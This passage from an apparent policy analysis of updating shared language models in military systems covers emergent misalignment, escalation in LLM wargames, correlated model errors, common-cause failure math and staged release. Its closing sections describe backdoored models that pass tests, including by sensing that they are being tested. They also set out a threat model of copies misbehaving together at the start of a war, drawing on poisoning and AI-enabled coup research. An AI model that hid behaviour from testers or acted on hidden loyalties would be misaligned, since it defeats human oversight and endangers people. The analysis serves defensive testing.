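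These experiments mostly change what the user asks, whereas the cautious line was in a system prompt shared by several applications. Sheng and Lu suggest studying system-prompt changes in future work. The closest evidence so far is Anthropic's test of its word limit for Claude Code, which found a 3% drop.

Training on a narrow task can affect behavior even more widely. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model on a smaller set of examples, often for one job. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the models could then become hostile or harmful on questions unrelated to programming, including questions about power and social views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later studies produced it in models from three families using bad medical advice, risky financial advice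 and recommendations of extreme sports, and a very small add-on to the weights was enough to cause it.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results for a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on risky financial data raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity while it ran to make it more honest. This raised its honesty score to between 75% and 79%, above the original level, but more than a fifth of its answers were still misaligned. Testers who checked only honesty would have thought the model was better than the original.

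These results undermine the assumption that training for one task affects only that task. They don't mean that ordinary fine-tuning makes a model malicious, because the researchers chose harmful training data on purpose. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage varies from question to question, so an integrator that fine-tunes a shared model should test it on a varied set of questions. The team could partly predict which questions would go wrong from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, which might eventually help testers choose their cases.

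### Advice in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues reported an early wargame with language models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes the design. In each run, eight copies of a model played different countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. The researchers tested five models, and each run started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a predictable pattern.

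GPT-4-Base, the only one of the five models not trained on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most. This suggests that changes to that stage of training could affect how readily a model escalates, and vendors repeat such training much more often than they build a model from scratch. But the evidence comes from only one model, which no vendor would normally release as a finished chatbot.

Later studies used many more scenarios. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios, expanded into 66,473 questions by swapping the countries involved. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models also tended to recommend less escalation when advising China or Russia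 than when advising the United States or Britain.

The larger Llama 3.1 model, with 70 billion parameters, was not in the more escalatory group. A planner might therefore get different advice from two Llama models with the same version number, and routing requests to the smaller one could make the advice more aggressive.

The 2026 nuclear benchmark included eight models, 151 scenarios and about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8% of answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Gemini was the most likely to choose no escalation, at 58%, but also the most likely to choose nuclear use, at 1.9%. An average would make Gemini look cautious and hide its nuclear-use answers, which matter most.

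The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The researchers set the temperature to 1, which allows a lot of variation. A military system could use a lower setting if the model supports it.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models led opposing states through nuclear crises over many turns. In one scenario, the model was told that its opponent was preparing to overthrow its government. Jensen and colleagues report that the models sometimes reduced their violence under pressure but never conceded or withdrew. Never backing down could be a serious flaw in a planning assistant, though a game that rewards survival may encourage it.

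These studies mainly compare different models, and there doesn't seem to be a published figure for how much a single model's crisis advice changes between versions. The best substitute is probably the 2023 opinion survey, in which 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Most of the change therefore came from the update, at least on questions about public opinion.

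Crisis advice may vary more from run to run. If a model recommends a threat in 80% of runs and restraint in 20%, two runs of the same version will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). A tester who ran the old and new versions once each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the update.

CSIS and Scale AI could measure the version effect fairly easily by rerunning their full 2025 question set, which they kept private because they planned to reuse it on newer models. The nuclear scenarios are public, so the Department could also run them on its current model and the proposed replacement before switching.

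### What a second vendor adds

Testers can compare an updated model with a second vendor's model. If the two agreed on nearly all of a program's test cases before the update and disagree on many afterward, testers should find out why. But agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues used two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer. They counted only questions that both models got wrong, to exclude agreement that comes from both being right. On a question with four options, two models picking independently and at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. They found that errors were substantially correlated, and more so between more accurate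 models.

The last finding is a problem for a buyer who chooses the two best models on the market. Those models will make fewer mistakes than weaker ones, but their mistakes will overlap more. Some of that overlap may come from misleading questions or errors in the answer key, and multiple-choice tests are very different from intelligence reports. Even so, a commander shouldn't treat a matching answer from ChatGPT as full confirmation of one from Gemini.

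The overlap also depends on the subject. In the nuclear benchmark, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers about escalation, but none did so about whether a state should seek nuclear weapons. A second opinion would add more in the first case. (The proliferation part had only 25 scenarios, compared with 76 for escalation, so the researchers may have missed smaller differences.)

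### Behavior that ordinary tests miss

The government's lawyers argued in the Anthropic case that a vendor could train an undisclosed restriction into a new version before delivering it. Researchers have shown that something similar is possible by creating backdoors, behaviors that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In a 2025 follow-up to earlier work on emergent misalignment, Chua and colleagues induced it in reasoning models by fine-tuning them with a backdoor.

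A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests because it answers normally when the trigger is absent. A larger test set helps only if it includes the trigger, and testers usually don't know what the trigger is. If it were a certain country's name combined with a request for targets, thousands of questions about logistics would not reveal it.

The change detectors described above don't solve this problem. They can help if someone secretly alters a model that should have stayed the same. But when a vendor openly delivers a new version, they will raise an alarm anyway, and they can't distinguish a hidden restriction from an improvement in grammar. Chauvin and colleagues mention backdoors as a possible cause of changes behind an API, but their log-probability tests covered only extra training, removed weights and random noise.

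This research supports the government's general point that tests can miss behavior a developer has trained in. It is not evidence that Anthropic or any other vendor has done so, since the researchers built their backdoors to study them. The risk doesn't depend on a vendor's politics, because an employee acting alone or an attacker who tampered with the training data could plant a backdoor at a company that had accepted all of the Department's terms.

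### An experiment on linked functions

No published study seems to have measured the effect of one update across several linked defense functions. The closest of these experiments is the 2023 Wikipedia task, in which a search program passed questions and results to GPT-4. The March version scored 1.2%, partly because it didn't write its replies in the format the program expected, so the program sometimes returned an error even when GPT-4 had found the right answer. The task tested one model in one application, and the failure was easy to see.

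The Department could run a fuller test with the three applications from the cautious-prompt example. The summarizer, the planning assistant and the targeting tool can each run the old or the new version, which gives eight combinations. Testing each combination five times on 200 past cases would take 8,000 passes through the whole chain. Testers would also have to keep the applications linked, so that the planning assistant reads the summaries produced in that run instead of a clean set from the archive.

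If targets disappeared when only the summarizer changed, the fault would be reaching the targeting tool through the summaries. If they disappeared when only the targeting tool changed, the cause would be the tool's own use of the new version. They might also disappear only when both changed, perhaps because the summaries were worded slightly more cautiously and the targeting tool was slightly stricter. In that case, each application would pass when tested alone with the new version, and the fault would appear only after all of them had switched.

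## The probability of a shared fault and what staged release can catch

A fault that appears only after three linked applications have all switched to a new version of a shared model will disrupt all three at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A short formula from reliability engineering can show roughly how much sharing a model adds to the risk.

### The beta-factor model

A nuclear plant has spare pumps so that cooling continues when one breaks, but the spares are of little use if a technician has miscalibrated all of them. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the first guideline on modeling such failures to a US reactor safety study of 1975. The beta-factor model is the usual tool today. A literature review that Punnekkat co-wrote attributes the model's popularity to its inclusion in IEC 61508, a safety standard for all industries.

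The model divides a component's failures into two groups, as ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains. A share β (beta) comes from a cause common to all the components, and the remaining share, 1 − β, is independent. If an update makes each of n functions fail with probability p, then:

**probability that all n fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ**

Here βp is the chance of a shared fault, and ((1 − β)p)ⁿ is the chance that n unrelated faults happen to coincide.

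This calculation covers the summarizer, the planning assistant and the targeting tool from the cautious-prompt example (n = 3). It assumes that an update has a 2% chance of making any given tool fail (p = 0.02) and that half of those failures are shared (β = 0.5). Both figures are illustrative, since nobody seems to have published real ones for military language models.

- Shared fault: 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01
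- Three separate faults at once: (0.5 × 0.02)³ = 0.000001
- All three functions fail: about 0.01, or one update in 100

If the failures were fully independent, the probability of all three functions failing together would be 0.02³ = 0.000008, or one update in 125,000. With six updates a year, this would happen about once in 17 years under the shared model and once in 21,000 years under independence. The expected number of failures per update is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 in both cases, so sharing a model makes failures more likely to happen together without making them more common.

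| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Updates after which all three fail | Updates after which at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 2.4% |

A manager who counted only how many updates caused trouble would prefer the bottom row, where trouble is rarest but usually affects every system. In the table, even a β of 0.1 makes a triple failure about 250 times as likely as under independence, so a rough value of β is enough to see the danger.

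The model is crude. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* points out that it assumes every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs, whereas a real update might spoil summaries and plans without affecting targeting. It also treats the three functions as equally likely to fail. β doesn't have to cover every link between them. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, common-cause events in a plant model represent dependencies that the model doesn't already show explicitly. An analyst could therefore model the path from the summarizer to the planning assistant separately and use β only for the shared weights and prompt.

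### Whether separately written programs fail separately

N-version programming is one way to reduce β. Different teams each write their own version of the same program, and the system runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile defense problem, all from the same specification. Each version ran on a million test inputs. The individual versions were very reliable, but more than one failed on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than independence would predict. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and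 Leveson, 1990) found that some programmers had made equivalent logical mistakes, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others.

When supporters of the method objected, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether failures are statistically independent. Their result doesn't show that extra versions are useless. With the illustrative numbers above, a two-out-of-three vote would fail 0.12% of the time if the versions were independent and about 1% of the time if half of their failures were shared, which is still half the 2% failure rate of a single version.

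Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish the independence of failures in extremely reliable software, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. They also reject treating independence as an axiom.

Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the method, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But if one language model writes all the versions, its tendencies are a new common cause of faults. Buying models from different companies avoids that problem, but the multiple-choice experiments found that those models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. Three programs can vote on whether to launch an interceptor, but voting is hard to apply to prose, because three summaries of the same reports may each emphasize something different without any of them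 being wrong.

### How many cases testers have to check

If a fault appears in a fraction q of cases, and testers check m cases chosen at random, the chance that they never see it is:

**probability of missing the fault = (1 − q)ᵐ**

If a fault affects one case per thousand (q = 0.001), checking 1,000 cases leaves a 37% chance of missing it, and checking 3,000 leaves a 5% chance. At ten minutes per case, checking 3,000 cases takes 500 hours.

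The formula assumes that testers recognize the fault whenever they see it. If they recognize it only half the time, the chance of missing it in 3,000 cases rises from 5% to 22%. Testers can easily overlook an overcautious summary because it looks like good practice. Checking 3,000 reports on the same week's events also gives less protection than the formula suggests, because similar cases tend to reveal the same faults.

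Manual testing is impractical for very rare faults. To be 95% confident that a fault affects fewer than one case in a million, testers need about three million cases without a failure. If one person spent ten minutes scoring each case, this would take 500,000 hours, or roughly 250 years of full-time work. Automated scoring reduces this work, if the scoring is accurate.

The size of the first group in a staged release therefore matters less than how much its members check. If a unit produces 500 summaries a day and staff compare one in ten with the original reports, they will check 700 in a two-week stage. The one-in-a-thousand fault then has an even chance of being missed. A unit a fifth of the size that checked half of its summaries would learn as much and expose fewer people to the fault.

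### Faults that appear only in war

Staged release relies on early users meeting the same conditions as later ones. If a fault appears only when an enemy is jamming signals and flooding the network with contradictory reports, then q is zero in peacetime. The chance of missing the fault is then (1 − 0)ᵐ, which is 1 for any number of cases, so extending the peacetime stage from two weeks to a year would not help.

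The same fault might be obvious in a war. If it affected a fifth of wartime cases, testers would have a 99% chance of seeing it within 20 such cases. They therefore need a few wartime cases more than thousands of ordinary ones.

The best source of test material is probably the records of recent operations. The Department could run a new version on reports from the campaign against Iran before releasing it to any unit. Exercises can add conditions that the campaign didn't include. But people have to think of a condition before they can test it, and Army officials in 1991 did not expect anyone to run a Patriot battery for as long as the crew at Dhahran did. Testers who use records of past operations also learn mostly about the previous enemy.

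A commander can reduce the remaining risk by treating the start of a war as a new stage of testing. Staff would check far more of the model's output in the first days of fighting, though that is when they have the least time to do it. Alternatively, the commander could freeze updates once fighting starts, so that the model does not change while other conditions are changing. The freeze would need an exception for repairs to the model.

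### Three stages in 42 days

A release could have three stages of 14 days each. A headquarters would get the new version first, then several units, and then the remaining users, under close monitoring, before the operator declared the release complete. The stages would take 42 days, 12 more than the Department's 30-day target allows, not counting delivery and security checks.

An operator has several ways to save time:

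- **Shorten each stage to ten days.** The release takes exactly 30 days. At 50 checked cases a day, the total falls from 2,100 to 1,500, and the chance of missing the one-in-a-thousand fault rises from 12% to 22%. Checking 70 cases a day would make up the difference.
- **Overlap the stages.** If a new group starts every week and each stage still lasts two weeks, the release takes 28 days. A fault that staff notice on day 10 has already reached two groups.
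- **Run all three at once.** The release takes 14 days, and the three groups together still check 2,100 cases. Everyone is exposed to the fault from the start.

Running the stages in parallel is therefore just as likely to reveal the fault as running them in succession, if the groups pool their results, but the fault reaches every group at once. When the stages run in succession, staff have a 50% chance of finding the fault before it reaches the second group and a 75% chance of finding it before it reaches the third. With parallel stages, the operator also cannot fix a problem in one group and try the repair on the next.

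If the target requires only that some military users have a new model within 30 days, a successive release meets it as soon as the first group starts using the model. If it means all users, the Department's approval process is often too slow even without stages. PYMNTS reports that, according to industry participants, approval for classified networks now takes less than three months, down from 18 months or more. Those times are for introducing an AI system, and a new version of an approved one may go faster. On the unclassified side, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported a date that the Department then missed by about eight weeks, which is longer than a 42-day release would have taken.

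### What the remedies cost

Staging an update by unit limits how many people it reaches. Operators can also separate the functions, keep a way to reverse the update, or buy from more than one company.

| Remedy | What it does | Main cost | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different update dates for different functions | Keeps a new fault from starting everywhere on one day | Mixed versions; known faults last longer | Faults that appear after every function has switched |
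| A retained old version | Shortens a failure | Memory, upkeep and the vendor's permission | The failure itself; bad output already in the files |
| A second vendor | Gives staff another tool and a comparison | A second set of prompts, cutoffs and tests | Mistakes that both models make; faults in the shared platform |
| Separate prompts | Confines a prompt change to one function | Every common fix must go into each prompt | Changes to weights, filters or serving software |

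Separate prompts are the easiest of these to introduce. If two fifths of the shared failures in the earlier calculation came from a common prompt, separating the prompts would reduce β from 0.5 to 0.3 and the chance of a triple failure from 1% to 0.6%. It would not reduce p, because three people editing three prompts can still make mistakes. An operator may also correct a dangerous instruction in two prompts and overlook the third, leaving the fault in one function while everyone believes it is gone.

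When systems update on different dates, one chain of work contains both versions for a time. If the summarizer switches on day 1, planning on day 15 and targeting on day 29, the chain is mixed for 28 days. With a new version every two months, the chain would be mixed nearly half the time, so testers would have to test mixed chains as a normal condition, along with chains that run a single version.

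The order of updates also matters. If the summarizer is updated first, changes in its summaries affect the older planning and targeting tools, as the 65% figure did in the cautious-prompt example. If the targeting tool is updated first, its faults don't pass through the other tools, but targeting mistakes can kill people. A safer sequence is to run the new summarizer alongside the old one and show its summaries only to analysts who are checking them, while the planning and targeting tools continue to receive the old summaries. This requires enough computing capacity to run both summarizers.

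Every function that waits for an update keeps the old version's mistakes. Suppose the old summarizer gets 1% of its summaries wrong in a way that the new version would correct. At 500 summaries a day, waiting 28 days produces 140 bad summaries. Suppose also that the new version has a 2% chance of a hidden fault that spoils 5% of summaries for 15 days before anyone finds it. The expected number of bad summaries from switching at once is 0.02 × 0.05 × 500 × 15 = 7.5.

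On those figures, waiting does far more harm than it prevents. That would change only if a new kind of error were about 19 times as harmful as an old one, which is unlikely for office summaries but quite possible for a targeting tool, particularly if staff have learned to correct the old errors and don't expect the new ones. A single waiting period for all functions is therefore hard to defend.

The Department of War has agreements with eight companies, which are meant to prevent what it calls "AI vendor lock", but the companies do not supply eight independent models. Microsoft and Amazon both sell OpenAI's models, so a fault in one OpenAI version could reach the Department through three of the eight companies: OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

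The models also use the same platform, Maven, which Palantir supplies to the whole Department. Maven can put data on shared maps, track targets and recommend available weapons, according to DefenseScoop (2026). A mistake in how it assembles prompts or passes on confidence figures could affect both ChatGPT and Grok. Someone at the Department would also have to decide which model each function uses and when to update each model. In November an anonymous source told Vincent that the AI office's previous Maven director had left the post and that several other senior roles there were unfilled.

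A spare vendor is most useful when staff use its model regularly. Emil Michael told Vincent that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Anthropic's model but found Grok much faster than either. If people pick a model to suit the mission, they will probably already know how to use more than one when they need to switch. But if they all choose ChatGPT for careful analysis and Grok for urgent questions, each kind of work still depends on one vendor.

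### An altered model that waits

The calculations above treat faults as accidents. A different argument concerns a model that somebody has altered on purpose, or one that is misaligned, meaning that its training has given it aims its developers did not intend. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warned that a small group could give AI systems hidden loyalties and use them to seize power once armed forces depended on them. Applied to military updates, the argument runs as follows:

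1. An attacker or an insider alters a model before delivery, or training makes it misaligned by accident.
2. The model behaves normally in tests, either because its trigger is absent or because it can tell that it is being tested.
3. The Department approves the version and installs it in many functions.
4. When the conditions are right, all the copies start to misbehave. They don't have to communicate, because copies with the same weights tend to respond alike to the same conditions.

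This is the worst case for both formulas, because the fraction q is zero until the trigger appears and β is close to 1. The timing is also worse than chance, because an attacker can choose a trigger that matches conditions on the first day of a war.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, collect evidence that the first step is practical. In one experiment, 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In 2025, the hacker Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. For the second step, Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as an American code base and the name of a particular organization, which a developer's own tests would be unlikely to combine.

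Some alterations are easier to find than others. Ordinary benchmarks are fairly good at revealing a model that an attacker has made less capable, and standard evaluations can expose a consistent political bias. The hardest to find is a secretly loyal model, which works toward an attacker's goals in many situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to do this but might soon gain them. Models have improved quickly since, so those limits may not last. No public evidence shows that anyone has planted any of these alterations in a model that the US military uses.

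Human review makes the plan harder to carry out, especially if the model misbehaves often. If staff have a 30% chance of noticing each bad output, ten bad outputs have only a 3% chance of all going unnoticed. Staff would probably catch a model that distorted summaries every day, but a single distortion at a decisive moment would have a 70% chance of going unnoticed. Omissions are even harder to notice. Banerjee and Aarne imagine, for example, a military system that avoids attacking targets with a certain visual marking. Speed weakens review further. DefenseScoop reports that Maven can cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it from hours to minutes or less.

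Limited access is a stronger defense against some of these dangers. A model that can only write text can't fire a weapon or change another program's settings, and on the evidence in the Anthropic case, a vendor can't send commands to a copy on a classified network. But a trigger could still reach the model without a live connection, in a message or photograph the military collects from an enemy. Models will also gain more access if the Department builds the agents its AI strategy calls for.

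The mix of vendors makes step 3 less likely to succeed everywhere. It protects less against poisoned public data, because several companies may train on the same web pages and code, though their filters differ and the same documents would not necessarily get into every model. Adding vendors also gives an attacker more companies to breach, which raises the chance that at least one model is compromised while lowering the chance that all of them are.

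The argument is therefore most convincing for a rare, well-timed backdoor in one vendor's model, and least convincing for a conspiracy that runs through every function for months unnoticed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models and intelligence agencies test developers' defenses. The Department could test its own checks in a similar way, by planting a harmless backdoor in a test copy of a model, sending the copy through the usual approval process without telling the testers, and recording how far it gets.
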